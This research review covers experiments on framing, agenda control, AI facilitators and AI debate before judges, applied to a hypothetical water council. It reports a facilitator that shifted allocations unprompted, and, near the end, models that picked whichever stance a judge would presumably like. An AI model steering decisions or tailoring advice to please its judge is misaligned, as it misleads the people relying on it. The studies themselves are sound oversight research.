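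In 60 games, the requester always asked for a plan that would help everyone, but only six games ended with one. Ali then told a second copy of the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan. Both copies already had the full table of payoffs and the same reminder that three yes votes were necessary. With the counts, the second copy reached an agreement that helped everyone in 31 of its 60 games. Across both sets of games, representatives approved all 37 offers that helped every group and vetoed all 83 that would have hurt one.

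The improvement is large, but 31 out of 60 is about what a proposer would achieve by picking plans at random, since two of the four plans helped everyone. If the proposer had put each request to a vote, all 60 games would presumably have ended in agreement. Ali notes that he didn't test this rule.

The agenda theorems usually assume a setter who knows what the voters will accept and uses that knowledge. Here the setter had everything it needed and still harmed its own group. An AI system that drafts options for a council might therefore lose good policies through incompetence, without any hidden preference. Ali also points out that the voting record shows only which representative blocked the deal. Only the record of requests shows that the same representative had asked for a compromise everyone could have accepted.

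These games are very weak evidence of how legislators bargain, because one model played all three parts, the payoffs were public numbers, and there was a single offer. Ali tested the counts only under unanimity and on one model, and a stronger model might find the acceptable plan without help. The results are more useful as a warning that models can vote correctly every time on the question they are given while another copy of the same model keeps choosing the wrong question.

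### A facilitator who moves the money

People are more likely to let an AI system run a meeting than to let it make the only offer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied AI facilitation with 879 people and $7,200 for charity. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a budget among three charities, and then each person entered a division. The researchers donated the money according to these divisions, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

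The smaller study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. In the larger one, with 675 people, each group held one discussion without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that mostly summarised, and one with a facilitator that watched for problems such as agreement without reasons and asked questions. Facilitation did not significantly improve consensus in either study. Most groups already agreed closely after talking, so there was little room for improvement.

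The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The average share in a group of three charities is a third of the budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of that share. Other charities' allocations also changed, some up and some down.

Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators shifted the allocations by repeating members' proposals. If one member suggests an unusual split and the facilitator restates it in a tidy summary, the numbers become a reference point and may look more legitimate than they did in the chat. Similarly, a neutral AI system that summarises the advisors' cases for the official could set the agenda in a small way by choosing which figure to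 repeat.

Parisi and colleagues planned the size of the study around consensus and describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory. The result is good evidence that a facilitator can shift an allocation without changing how much people agree, but the 5.5-point figure should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Even so, a council that checked only whether members agreed more would miss the effect.

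Committee members wouldn't necessarily notice how a facilitator affects their discussion. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, yet turns were divided as unequally as without one. Right after each discussion, participants rated how heard they felt at 4.4 out of 5 with a facilitator and 4.5 without one.

Of the experiments with language models, this one is most like a real meeting, because people made the decisions and real money was at stake. It was still very different from a legislature, because the participants were strangers who had little reason to disagree. A facilitator might do more good, or more harm, where members have opposed interests and different information.

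The facilitators also had no say over the options. The researchers had chosen nine charities in advance, looking for a variety of causes and a score above 90% from the rating service Charity Navigator. They drew each set of three at random, so nobody could help a charity by picking weak rivals for it. But a charity left off the list of nine could not receive any money, however well a participant argued for it, whereas facilitators shifted the budget by a few points at most.

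### Who wrote the priorities

Another 2026 study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues), used language models to argue about AI policy on people's behalf. Each AI agent interviewed the person it would represent and then spoke for that person in a discussion among five agents. A separate agent, the Policy Writer, drafted the group's policy. In most of the experiments, the people were simulated characters whose life stories a language model had written.

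The researchers began with an open question, asking the agents to write rules for swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents had agreed by the earliest point at which the Policy Writer could stop. More than 90% of the policies required humans to approve some kinds of action. When shown a policy from another group, 69% of the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in it, compared with 90% for their own group's policy.

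Broad rules seemed to please nearly everyone, so Anthis and colleagues changed the question. They asked the agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so more for one meant less for another. The form of the question therefore contributed a lot to the agents' disagreements in the later experiments. An official might also conclude from this comparison that an open question can produce easy agreement that hides the hard choices, while a forced division can produce conflict between aims that people would happily pursue together.

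When a group divides a fixed budget, we can measure how close its decision came to what each person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 each, a fifth of the money would have to move to make the two budgets match, so they are 80% similar. In 6,000 discussions between agents that all used Google's Gemini models, the final budget was on average 75% similar to the budget of each person represented, and 69% similar to the budgets of people whom other groups had represented on the same topic. Having a representative in the discussion therefore raised similarity by about six percentage points.

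Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their person's preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later. The similarity was 73.9% for the person whose agent spoke first in each round and 75.7% for the one whose agent spoke fifth. That 1.8-point gap is more than a quarter of the total benefit of being represented. Speaking later also helped in the main experiment, which mixed models from several companies. Whoever arranges the speakers in a debate with several advisors thus has a modest form of order control, even if there is only one vote.

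Anthis and colleagues wrote the list of six topics themselves, along with four priorities for each. Each topic also had a sentence of introduction. For AI and the economy, the priorities were to use AI for growth, protect human jobs by law, tax AI companies more, and pay everyone a basic income. An agent could move money among these four, but it couldn't spend any on retraining workers, for example, or argue for a smaller budget.

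The 746 real people in the last experiment also divided money among priorities the researchers had chosen. Each tried three methods. They rated joining the agents' discussion in person 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent 6.9, and telling a single AI system what they wanted and letting it write the budget 6.1. They also changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points after joining the discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. Because the ratings only compare ways of dividing the money, an official can't tell from them whether even the satisfied participants would have chosen those priorities.

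The researchers published their criteria for the wording. They wanted descriptions that people without technical knowledge could follow, that covered major AI policy topics, and that led the simulated people to split the money roughly evenly among the four priorities. The last criterion suits an experiment that needs disagreement, but it would be a strange one for a government's question. A council would presumably want to know if nearly everyone agreed, and a list balanced this way makes that harder to see.

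## Experiments on wording and on options left out

In the committee experiments, conveners and chairs gained influence by controlling who could propose an option and when. A question setter can also influence a choice by rewording the options without changing them or their order. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) devised the best-known test of this in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that threatened to kill 600 people. Each participant read one of two descriptions of the programmes.

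| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Share who chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people live | one-in-three chance that all 600 live, otherwise nobody does | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people die | one-in-three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do | 22% |

A programme that saves 200 of the 600 lets 400 die, so both rows describe the same pair of programmes. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. The wording alone changed the share of people choosing the certain programme by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk with gains but take risks to avoid losses. Many researchers have repeated the experiment. A 1998 meta-analysis, described by Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*,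 found a reliable effect whose size depends on how the experimenters design the task.

The water council's staff could do the same with a single number. Suppose a drought plan guarantees water to 200 of the region's 600 farms. The staff could truthfully write that the plan protects 200 farms or that it cuts off 400. Judging by the disease problem, members who read about the 400 lost farms would be more willing to gamble on an untried alternative.

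The resolutions "build a reservoir" and "borrow to flood the upper valley" differ in content as well as wording. Only the second mentions the debt and the valley, so a member who objects to it may have learned something about the project. Slanted wording of this kind is harder to condemn because every short description of a project leaves something out.

### Politicians and officials

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common decision-making errors as people outside politics. How outcomes were described strongly affected which risks they took, and they were more likely than other people to stick with a policy that the experimenters presented as the status quo. In the water case, the fallback may therefore win more votes if staff call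 it "the present policy" than if they call it "a year's delay".

In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri studied people who prepare and carry out policy for politicians. The participants worked at the World Bank and at the UK's Department for International Development, which then ran British foreign aid. Banuri and colleagues report in *The Biases of Policymakers* that these professionals took risks to avoid losses but avoided risk when they stood to gain. Their ideology also influenced how they interpreted data, even though their employers' explicit mission was impartial, evidence-informed policy.

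Officials like these would write the water council's briefing. If a consultant presents a forecast to them as a list of losses, they may favour the riskier projects when they draw up the options, and so slant the council's question without meaning to.

Banuri and colleagues also had some of the professionals discuss their decisions, and concluded that deliberation may reduce some of the biases. The participants were colleagues from similar institutions and had no assigned sides to defend.

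### What an opponent can correct

Experiments that present opposing descriptions support the idea of a debate more directly. In *Political Preference Formation*, James Druckman (2004) used problems like the one about the disease. The framing effect weakened when participants also read the opposite wording or talked with people who had read it. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested arguments that stress different considerations on issues such as managing urban growth. Competition changed the influence of these arguments but did not remove it. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other, but a strong argument had more influence than a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often.

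This is good news for policy debates, because the opposing advisor has a strong incentive to supply the missing description. If the resolution is worded as "securing the city's water", the advisor against it will bring up the debt and the valley. The correction depends on the opponent having a strong argument and delivering it about as well as the other side. In a consultancy, no one has the job of supplying the missing description.

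An opponent still can't restore an option that the resolution leaves out. Arguing for one may even do harm, because hearing about another option can change how people judge the original ones. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Ezio Di Nucci found in 2013 that people became much less willing to intervene after he introduced a third option, in which the bystander sacrifices himself (reported in Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*). In the water debate, talk of higher prices could likewise make the reservoir seem unnecessary and so lead people to favor delay.

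### The same dilemmas with two options and with four

Choi and colleagues collected 307 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and added two more options to each to measure how often people choose something outside the original pair. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest put an AI system in a risky situation, for example in healthcare or education.

One of these was a compromise, which makes a concrete trade-off that keeps a main aim of each side. The other was a "reframed" option, which changes the conflict by bringing in a new principle, an overlooked party or a different time scale. If the water council had to choose between the reservoir and rationing, a compromise might be a smaller reservoir with rationing in drought years, and a reframed option might be a contract to buy water from a neighbouring city.

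People with postgraduate training wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered the results. Five people then judged each dilemma with all four options in view, and the researchers took the winner of their vote as the human choice. Fifteen language models judged the same dilemmas. The table gives the share of choices that went to either added option.

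| Who chose | When people wrote the added options | When GPT-5 wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| All 15 models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

People preferred an option outside the original pair in about six dilemmas out of ten, whoever had written it. They chose the compromise more often than the reframed option, by 34.8% to 25.6% when people had written both. An organiser who offered only the two original actions would have left out the option people liked best in most of these dilemmas, even if they had described both neutrally.

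The figure of six in ten may not apply to policy questions. The writers had to add realistic options that eased the conflict, so the list contained no bad ones, whereas a council's staff may drop an option because it's illegal or hopeless. The instructions also told the models to consider ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution, which may have favoured the compromise, and the rates changed when the researchers varied the prompt. In the dilemmas from films, participants rarely chose either added option when safety was at stake. The experiment is still strong evidence that people's preference between two options is a poor guide to whether they want either of them.

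For the models, the share doubled when GPT-5 wrote the added options. Choi and colleagues call this contrast descriptive rather than causal. No dilemma had both a human-written and a GPT-5-written version of the added options, so the result doesn't establish that language models favour options written by a language model. GPT-5 may have been given dilemmas that allowed better compromises, and the models may have been responding to that rather than to who wrote the options.

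The human choices count somewhat against that explanation. If GPT-5 had received easier dilemmas, people should probably have picked its options more often too, but those options' share of human choices barely changed. People and models might react differently to the same dilemma, though, so the comparison can't settle the question. Testing each dilemma with both kinds of added option would come much closer to settling it.

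If the preference is real, it matters who drafts a council's list. If staff add options written by one model to their own and then ask other models which to defend, nearly all the advisors could pick the machine-written ones. These figures suggest that a human judge wouldn't share the preference, but the judge could still hear a debate in which no advisor defended the staff's own ideas.

The longer list also changed which values the choices reflected. Choi and colleagues had another model label the values behind each chosen option, and compared the results with judgements that people and models had made with only two options. In the dilemmas from films, freedom fell by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points among the seven models reported in detail, but by only 0.8 points among people. An advisor that picks from a longer list may therefore drop a consideration that the judge still cares about.

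Models are at least useful for thinking of options. GPT-5's compromises won 58.0% of head-to-head comparisons and human-written ones won 29.3%. But reframed options by people and by GPT-5 scored almost the same for feasibility, at 43.0% and 43.8%. So a council's staff might sensibly ask a model for ideas and then check whether the ideas would work.

### How wording changes an advisor's answer

The experiments so far are mostly about judges. The advisors also read the question, and in an open debate they choose which answer to defend based on how they read it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 decisions in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and consumer law. Each prompt asked whether to go ahead and gave either the chance of success, such as 80%, or, in the loss version, the equivalent 20% chance of not succeeding.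 The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete comparisons. Of these changes, 98.1% involved "uncertain", and the rest, 0.63% of all comparisons, flipped between "yes" and "no". The most common change, in 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. Another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of the changes, so when the recommendation changed, the failure wording nearly always pushed it against acting.

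A shift like this would matter a good deal in an open debate. Suppose two advisors are deciding whether to back a reservoir that has a 60% chance of being ready before the next drought. If the staff write that it has a 40% chance of being late, an advisor that would have been undecided may oppose the project, and the reservoir may lose its only advocate. An assigned debate avoids this problem because an advisor told to defend the reservoir has to do so under either wording.

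The effect was far larger than the models' ordinary inconsistency. In a smaller test with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers differed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when it was opposite. Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the same prompts.

| Treatment of the question | Recommendations that changed with the wording |
|---|---|
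| No remedy | 34.2% |
| Instruction to work from the underlying probabilities | 22.8% |
| Rewriting step that states both probabilities | 6.7% |

The rewriting step brought the changes down to about the level of ordinary inconsistency. Any council could easily adopt it by requiring briefings to give the chance of failure next to every chance of success. A debate might have some of the same effect, because an opponent who hears "40% chance of being late" has a reason to reply "60% chance of being on time". This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues had no opposing advisors. They also point out that advice can be consistent and still be bad.

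In some tasks the wording matters much more. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living person picks A or B. Anyone who picks A survives, but those who pick B die if fewer than half of all people pick B. One prompt described the outcomes roughly this way, from the individual's point of view. In the other, everyone survives if a majority picks B, and those who picked B die if a majority picks A.

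The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual wording and in 68.8% with the collective wording. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%. Wang and Zhang treat the prompts as logically equivalent, which they are except in an exact tie. But only the individual wording includes the statement that A is safe. With the collective wording, a model has to infer this, so the gap probably reflects both sensitivity to tone and a failure to draw an easy inference. All 82 models saw the same two short texts, and a different pair might have produced a much smaller gap.

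Something similar could happen when a council considers voluntary water saving. The council might write in its briefing that a household that saves water gains nothing unless most others do too, or that everyone keeps their supply if most households save. The facts are nearly the same, but an advisor may recommend the scheme after reading one version and not the other.

Shared evidence seems to limit the effect of wording. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in opposite ways, for instance how effective or how ineffective it was. Another model judged whether two answers drew the same conclusion from the trials. Answers to the same question agreed 76.2% of the time, and answers to opposite questions 72.0%.

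The four-point gap is small compared with the 24% of cases where models contradicted themselves on an identical question. It grew to almost eight points in longer conversations, where the simulated patient kept pressing a hopeful or a gloomy view. An official who questions an advisor over several rounds could sway its answers in the same way without noticing. Technical and plain versions of the questions produced similar gaps, so simpler language wouldn't solve the problem or make it worse.

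### Reading more before choosing

Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models four scenarios similar to the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage to city equipment and a wildfire. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. Before choosing between a safe option and a gamble, a model could read up to a set number of information cards on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each model chose the safe option under the loss wording than under the gain wording.

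| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The gap usually shrank as the models read more, though GPT-4o-mini's ended larger than it began. The narrowing was partly due to the content of the cards, most of which gave reasons against the gamble and so pushed the models towards the safe option whatever the wording. The models also answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them, and this change of format may have had its own effect. Any briefing that favours one option could narrow a framing gap in the same way, so a small gap doesn't prove that the advice is neutral.

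Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When students had read at most one card, their decisions differed by 19 points between the gain and loss scenarios. When they had read more, there was no clear difference. But the students chose how much to read, and the loss scenarios always came last and covered different topics. Reading may protect people from framing, but it is just as possible that careful people both read more and resist framing.

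### Whether reasoning models are immune

All six of those models answered directly, without first reasoning step by step. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that conversational models changed their choices with the gain or loss wording and with the order of the two options. Reasoning models, which developers train to solve mathematical problems step by step, were little affected by either, and mostly chose the option that paid more on average. Comparisons between pairs of open models with and without this mathematical training suggested that it was the main cause of the difference. In the same experiment, 360 people were less sensitive to the wording than the conversational models were.

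The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a council using a reasoning model still needs to pay attention to wording. In their study, GPT-5 changed 33.4% of its recommendations and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 32.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the reasoning models in the study by Ge and colleagues, where it appeared immune.

| Experiment | What the models had to decide | Answers available | Effect of the wording |
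|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | which of two gambles to take, mostly with payoffs and odds in view | either gamble | small for reasoning models, large for conversational ones |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | a sure outcome or a gamble | safe or risky | large without cards, in models answering directly |
| Zhang and colleagues | whether to go ahead, given a chance of success | yes, no or uncertain | about a third of recommendations changed |

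The results for models that answer directly are consistent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were sensitive to wording in both experiments with gambles.

The conflict over reasoning models has at least two plausible explanations. A gamble with stated payoffs has a calculable answer, and a model that does the arithmetic will get the same result from either description. Most scenarios in the advice experiment didn't say how much a success was worth or how bad a failure would be, so a model had to judge whether a 40% chance of failure was acceptable, and the wording could affect that judgment.

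The available answers also differed. Ge and colleagues made every model pick one of two gambles, while nearly all the changes Zhang and colleagues found were to or from "uncertain". A forced choice can't show that a model has become less sure. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were very rare in the advice experiment, which looks more like the stability of the reasoning models. But an undecided model that had to choose might have gone either way, so the two results can't be treated as equal just by discarding the uncertain answers.

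The other evidence is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of their scenarios in a conversational style, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed only 14.1% of its recommendations, compared with 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini. In the medical questions, even GPT-5.1, another reasoning model that was unaffected by the wording of gambles, gave consistent answers less often when the questions leaned in opposite directions. Ge and colleagues based their finding on only three pairs of gambles. Nobody seems to have tested the same reasoning models on both kinds of task with both kinds of answer, which would be the obvious way to find out which explanation is right.

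Public policy questions resemble the advice questions more than the gambles, because a council rarely knows the payoffs and "not yet" is almost always an option. Until someone runs the missing experiment, it would be sensible to assume that a reasoning model will compare two reservoirs with known cost estimates consistently, but that the wording may still influence its answer when the question is whether the city should build one at all.

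### Whether different models propose different options

An open question brings in options missing from the staff's list only if the advisors suggest different things. Models from different companies may not be independent sources of ideas, because they may have learned from much the same text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 70 models to open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers, sometimes with long stretches of identical wording. In their main illustration, they asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

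Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the evidence establishes less than it seems to. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which would differ anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs passed the original threshold for similarity. The original pairs still passed it two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also noted that the original study had collected no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

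The researchers' own data on metaphors are more worrying for policy debates than their paper's title suggests. They asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Comparisons to a weaver came fourth, at 13.6%. The researchers don't dispute that one idea dominated, but they dispute the description of two clusters because the answers also included many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier, a candle or a calligrapher.

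Most of the rare ideas came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and 26 of the 37 metaphors in the whole set never appeared. Five of the 15 models produced most of the lists. Asking each advisor for the best water policy may therefore yield the same popular answer from all of them, while asking each for ten policies could turn up some that a single answer would have left out. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so the wording of an open question affects the range of answers it gets.

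*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) later added the missing comparison with people. It covered 23 models in 13 languages, and in every language the models' answers were more alike than human answers. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, repeated answers from one model scored 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people about 0.66. Consulting a second model therefore brought more variety than asking the first one again, but less than consulting a second person. The measure compares whole texts, so some of the similarity among models may come from a shared writing style. The study also had only about three human authors to compare with each model.

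*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar finding from standard creativity tests. Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did, even after adjusting for differences in response structure.

None of these experiments tested policy proposals, and no budget, law or geography narrows the answers to a request for a metaphor. The constraints on a water plan might make all proposals more alike, including those of human experts. The nearest evidence on policy comes from the open discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran, where agents speaking for different people nearly always settled on the same broad rule.

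The risk for a council is that two advisors both propose the reservoir, each for good reasons, and debate only its size. Under rules like Sornwanee's, in which a shared answer ends the debate, they would not argue at all. In either case, a staff member, resident or rival expert who suggests higher prices before the debate would widen the options more than a third advisor would.

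## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

Researchers who test AI debate usually measure accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge picks the answer the researchers already know is right. This requires a question with a right answer, and nearly always a pair of answers that includes it, but a council debating a reservoir may have neither. The accuracy figures therefore show how well debate helps a judge choose after somebody has written a sound question, and readers can learn little from them without knowing how the researchers got their questions.

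### Questions from a reading test

Julian Michael and colleagues took the questions for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. QuALITY's writers had supplied four answers to each question and marked one as correct. The judge in each debate chose between that answer and the wrong one that careful readers had most often called the best distractor. Michael and colleagues used only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text and everyone got right with unlimited time.

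The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, could read the story and quote from it. The judges saw only the arguments and the quotations. They chose the answer marked correct in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, they did so in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two formats.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same collection and the same rule for picking the two answers, but all their debaters were language models. They kept only questions that readers had rated as unambiguous. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The figures for language-model judges were 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive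 debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

The choice of the wrong answer also affected these debates. Khan and colleagues noticed that models often concede when defending an incorrect answer. Using the best distractor reduced the problem, because the stories were ambiguous enough to support some case for it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, generally paired the right answer with a wrong one picked at random, which should be easier to beat. A council's staff make a similar choice when they choose an alternative to the reservoir. If they pick a hopeless one, its advocate may more or less give up, and the reservoir will win without much of a test.

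A council that chooses between two debated policies can adopt the best one only if it is in the debate. Suppose council members pick the better of two policies 88% of the time, and the city's best policy is one of the two in half of all debates. They would then adopt the best policy 44% of the time. Perfect judgement would raise this to 50%, while getting the best policy into every debate would raise it to 88%. Both starting figures are assumptions, and nobody knows whether officials judge policies as well as Khan and colleagues' annotators judged stories.

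### Bad questions

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge got the answer wrong, and listed the causes. One cause was a "bad question", meaning that the question presupposed something false or the marked answer was plainly wrong. They found this in 13% of the wrong debates and 4% of the wrong consultancies. The percentages fit totals of 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so they probably represent three debates and one consultancy, far too few to show that bad questions affect debates more. The judge misread the question in another 17% of the wrong debates, about four cases.

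The count probably understates the problem, since it covers only verdicts that disagreed with the answer key. A judge who guesses what the question's writer had in mind can pick the marked answer to a bad question, and the verdict then counts as a success. The debaters also rated how correct the marked answer was. They called it completely arguable 10% of the time and incorrect 3% of the time, even though the questions had passed a strict filter, with every careful reader in the original collection choosing the marked answer. The resolution about the reservoir does not go through a filter like this.

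Khan and colleagues made a similar list of errors. Their judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, or 161 of 953 judgements in all. The list has no category for bad questions, perhaps because they had dropped the ambiguous ones beforehand. An error could have several causes. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the advocate of the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. But in 26% the right answer was hard to prove with quotations at all, and in 14% it was only implicit in the story. These last two problems come from the question, and a better debater could only partly overcome them.

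Michael and colleagues suggested that with real users, whose questions have no answer key, debaters could ask the judge about the situation and reasons behind the question before committing to an answer. They also warned that debaters might persuade a judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. Giving the advisors more say over the question can therefore move the power to abuse its framing from the staff to the advisors.

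### Factual claims on which people disagree

Salman Rahman and colleagues chose claims closer to public policy for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They started with COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers and labelled true or false. A language model screened the claims on criteria such as whether a false version would sound plausible, and the researchers then selected 121 by hand. The only possible answers were "true" and "false", one of which was always right, so no debater could win by arguing that a claim was true but beside the point.

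The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The debaters and consultants were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to the relevant sources. Each judge gave an answer before and after the discussion.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
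| Mainstream views | 64.2%, then 71.1% | 63.4%, then 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0%, then 69.0% | 59.3%, then 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Among the sceptics, its advantage over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance. The consultant argued for a side chosen at random, so it defended the wrong answer half the time. When it argued against judges who had started with the right answer, only 49% of them still had it at the end.

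One claim the researchers cite is that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. A judge can evaluate this claim correctly and still be no better prepared to decide whether a city should recommend masks, because that decision depends more on whether cloth masks work better than no mask. A debate over this true claim might even make the judge less supportive of masks. The experiment can't show whether that happened, because the judges never made a policy choice.

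In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and fixed both answers, the sides and the broad line of argument before the debate began. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and ten narrower points on each. For every point they wrote one true statement and one false one, without having specialists check them. They assigned the statements to two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and told each to keep to a general position, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. They feared that without this rule, models trained to be truthful would drift towards the same view in different words.

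Debate raised the accuracy of the human judges from 41% to 58%, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The starting figure is low partly because about half of the judges had a mistaken general belief about the topic. The final score is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The result is good evidence that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs, but it gives an official little reason to trust a single verdict. Confident verdicts were more reliable. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 75% of answers given with at least 85% confidence were right, but only 28% of answers were that confident.

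Some judges read a debate on one point and then answered a question about another point on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% before reading the debate, a gain that could be due to chance. If a larger study confirmed the gain, choosing which claim to debate would also affect what judges believe about related claims. A debate about whether the reservoir would keep the taps running might change what council members believe about its cost, even if nobody had argued about cost.

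AI judges did less well. These results are for models without any instruction to hold a particular belief:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The first and last changes were statistically significant, and the middle one fell just short. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew most of the facts already. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a mistaken general belief, debate reduced its accuracy from 13% to 8%. They also told it to change its mind if the reasons were good enough, so it may have followed only one of two conflicting instructions. Hanson's design, in which a language model judges policy debates, would need stronger evidence than these results.

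A council has several judges, so results for groups are relevant. When groups of people read a debate and then voted, their accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. When votes were weighted by confidence, it rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further. In panels of seven copies of one AI model, outnumbered judges who had the right answer abandoned it 17% of the time, and those who had the wrong answer corrected it 9% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas. All these groups chose between two statements, so no majority cycle could arise.

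### Questions with no right answer

The study closest to a policy debate is an earlier one by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 300 questions at random from three existing collections. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Each had two possible stances and no correct answer, so instead of accuracy the researchers looked at which stance the debaters chose, who won and how consistently the judge decided. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

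They first had to find out what the debaters believed. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then asked paraphrased versions and dropped any question on which a model changed its stance, which left 145 of the 300. This made sense for their purpose, because a belief that changes with the wording is hardly a belief. But it also removed the questions on which rewording the resolution might have changed the debate. The 155 dropped questions don't show that wording swayed any single model half the time, because one model's change was enough to exclude a question, and models sometimes contradict themselves even when the wording stays the same.

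Before each consultancy, and before each debate in which the models took turns to speak, one model chose which stance to defend. (In debates with simultaneous speeches, each model argued for both stances in separate debates, so neither chose.) When the researchers gave the model a fictional description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own belief, all four models often switched to the stance that the judge would presumably like. They rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. The actual judge had instructions to be objective. An official's views on reservoirs are often public, so an advisor choosing its own side could easily adapt to a real person in the same way.

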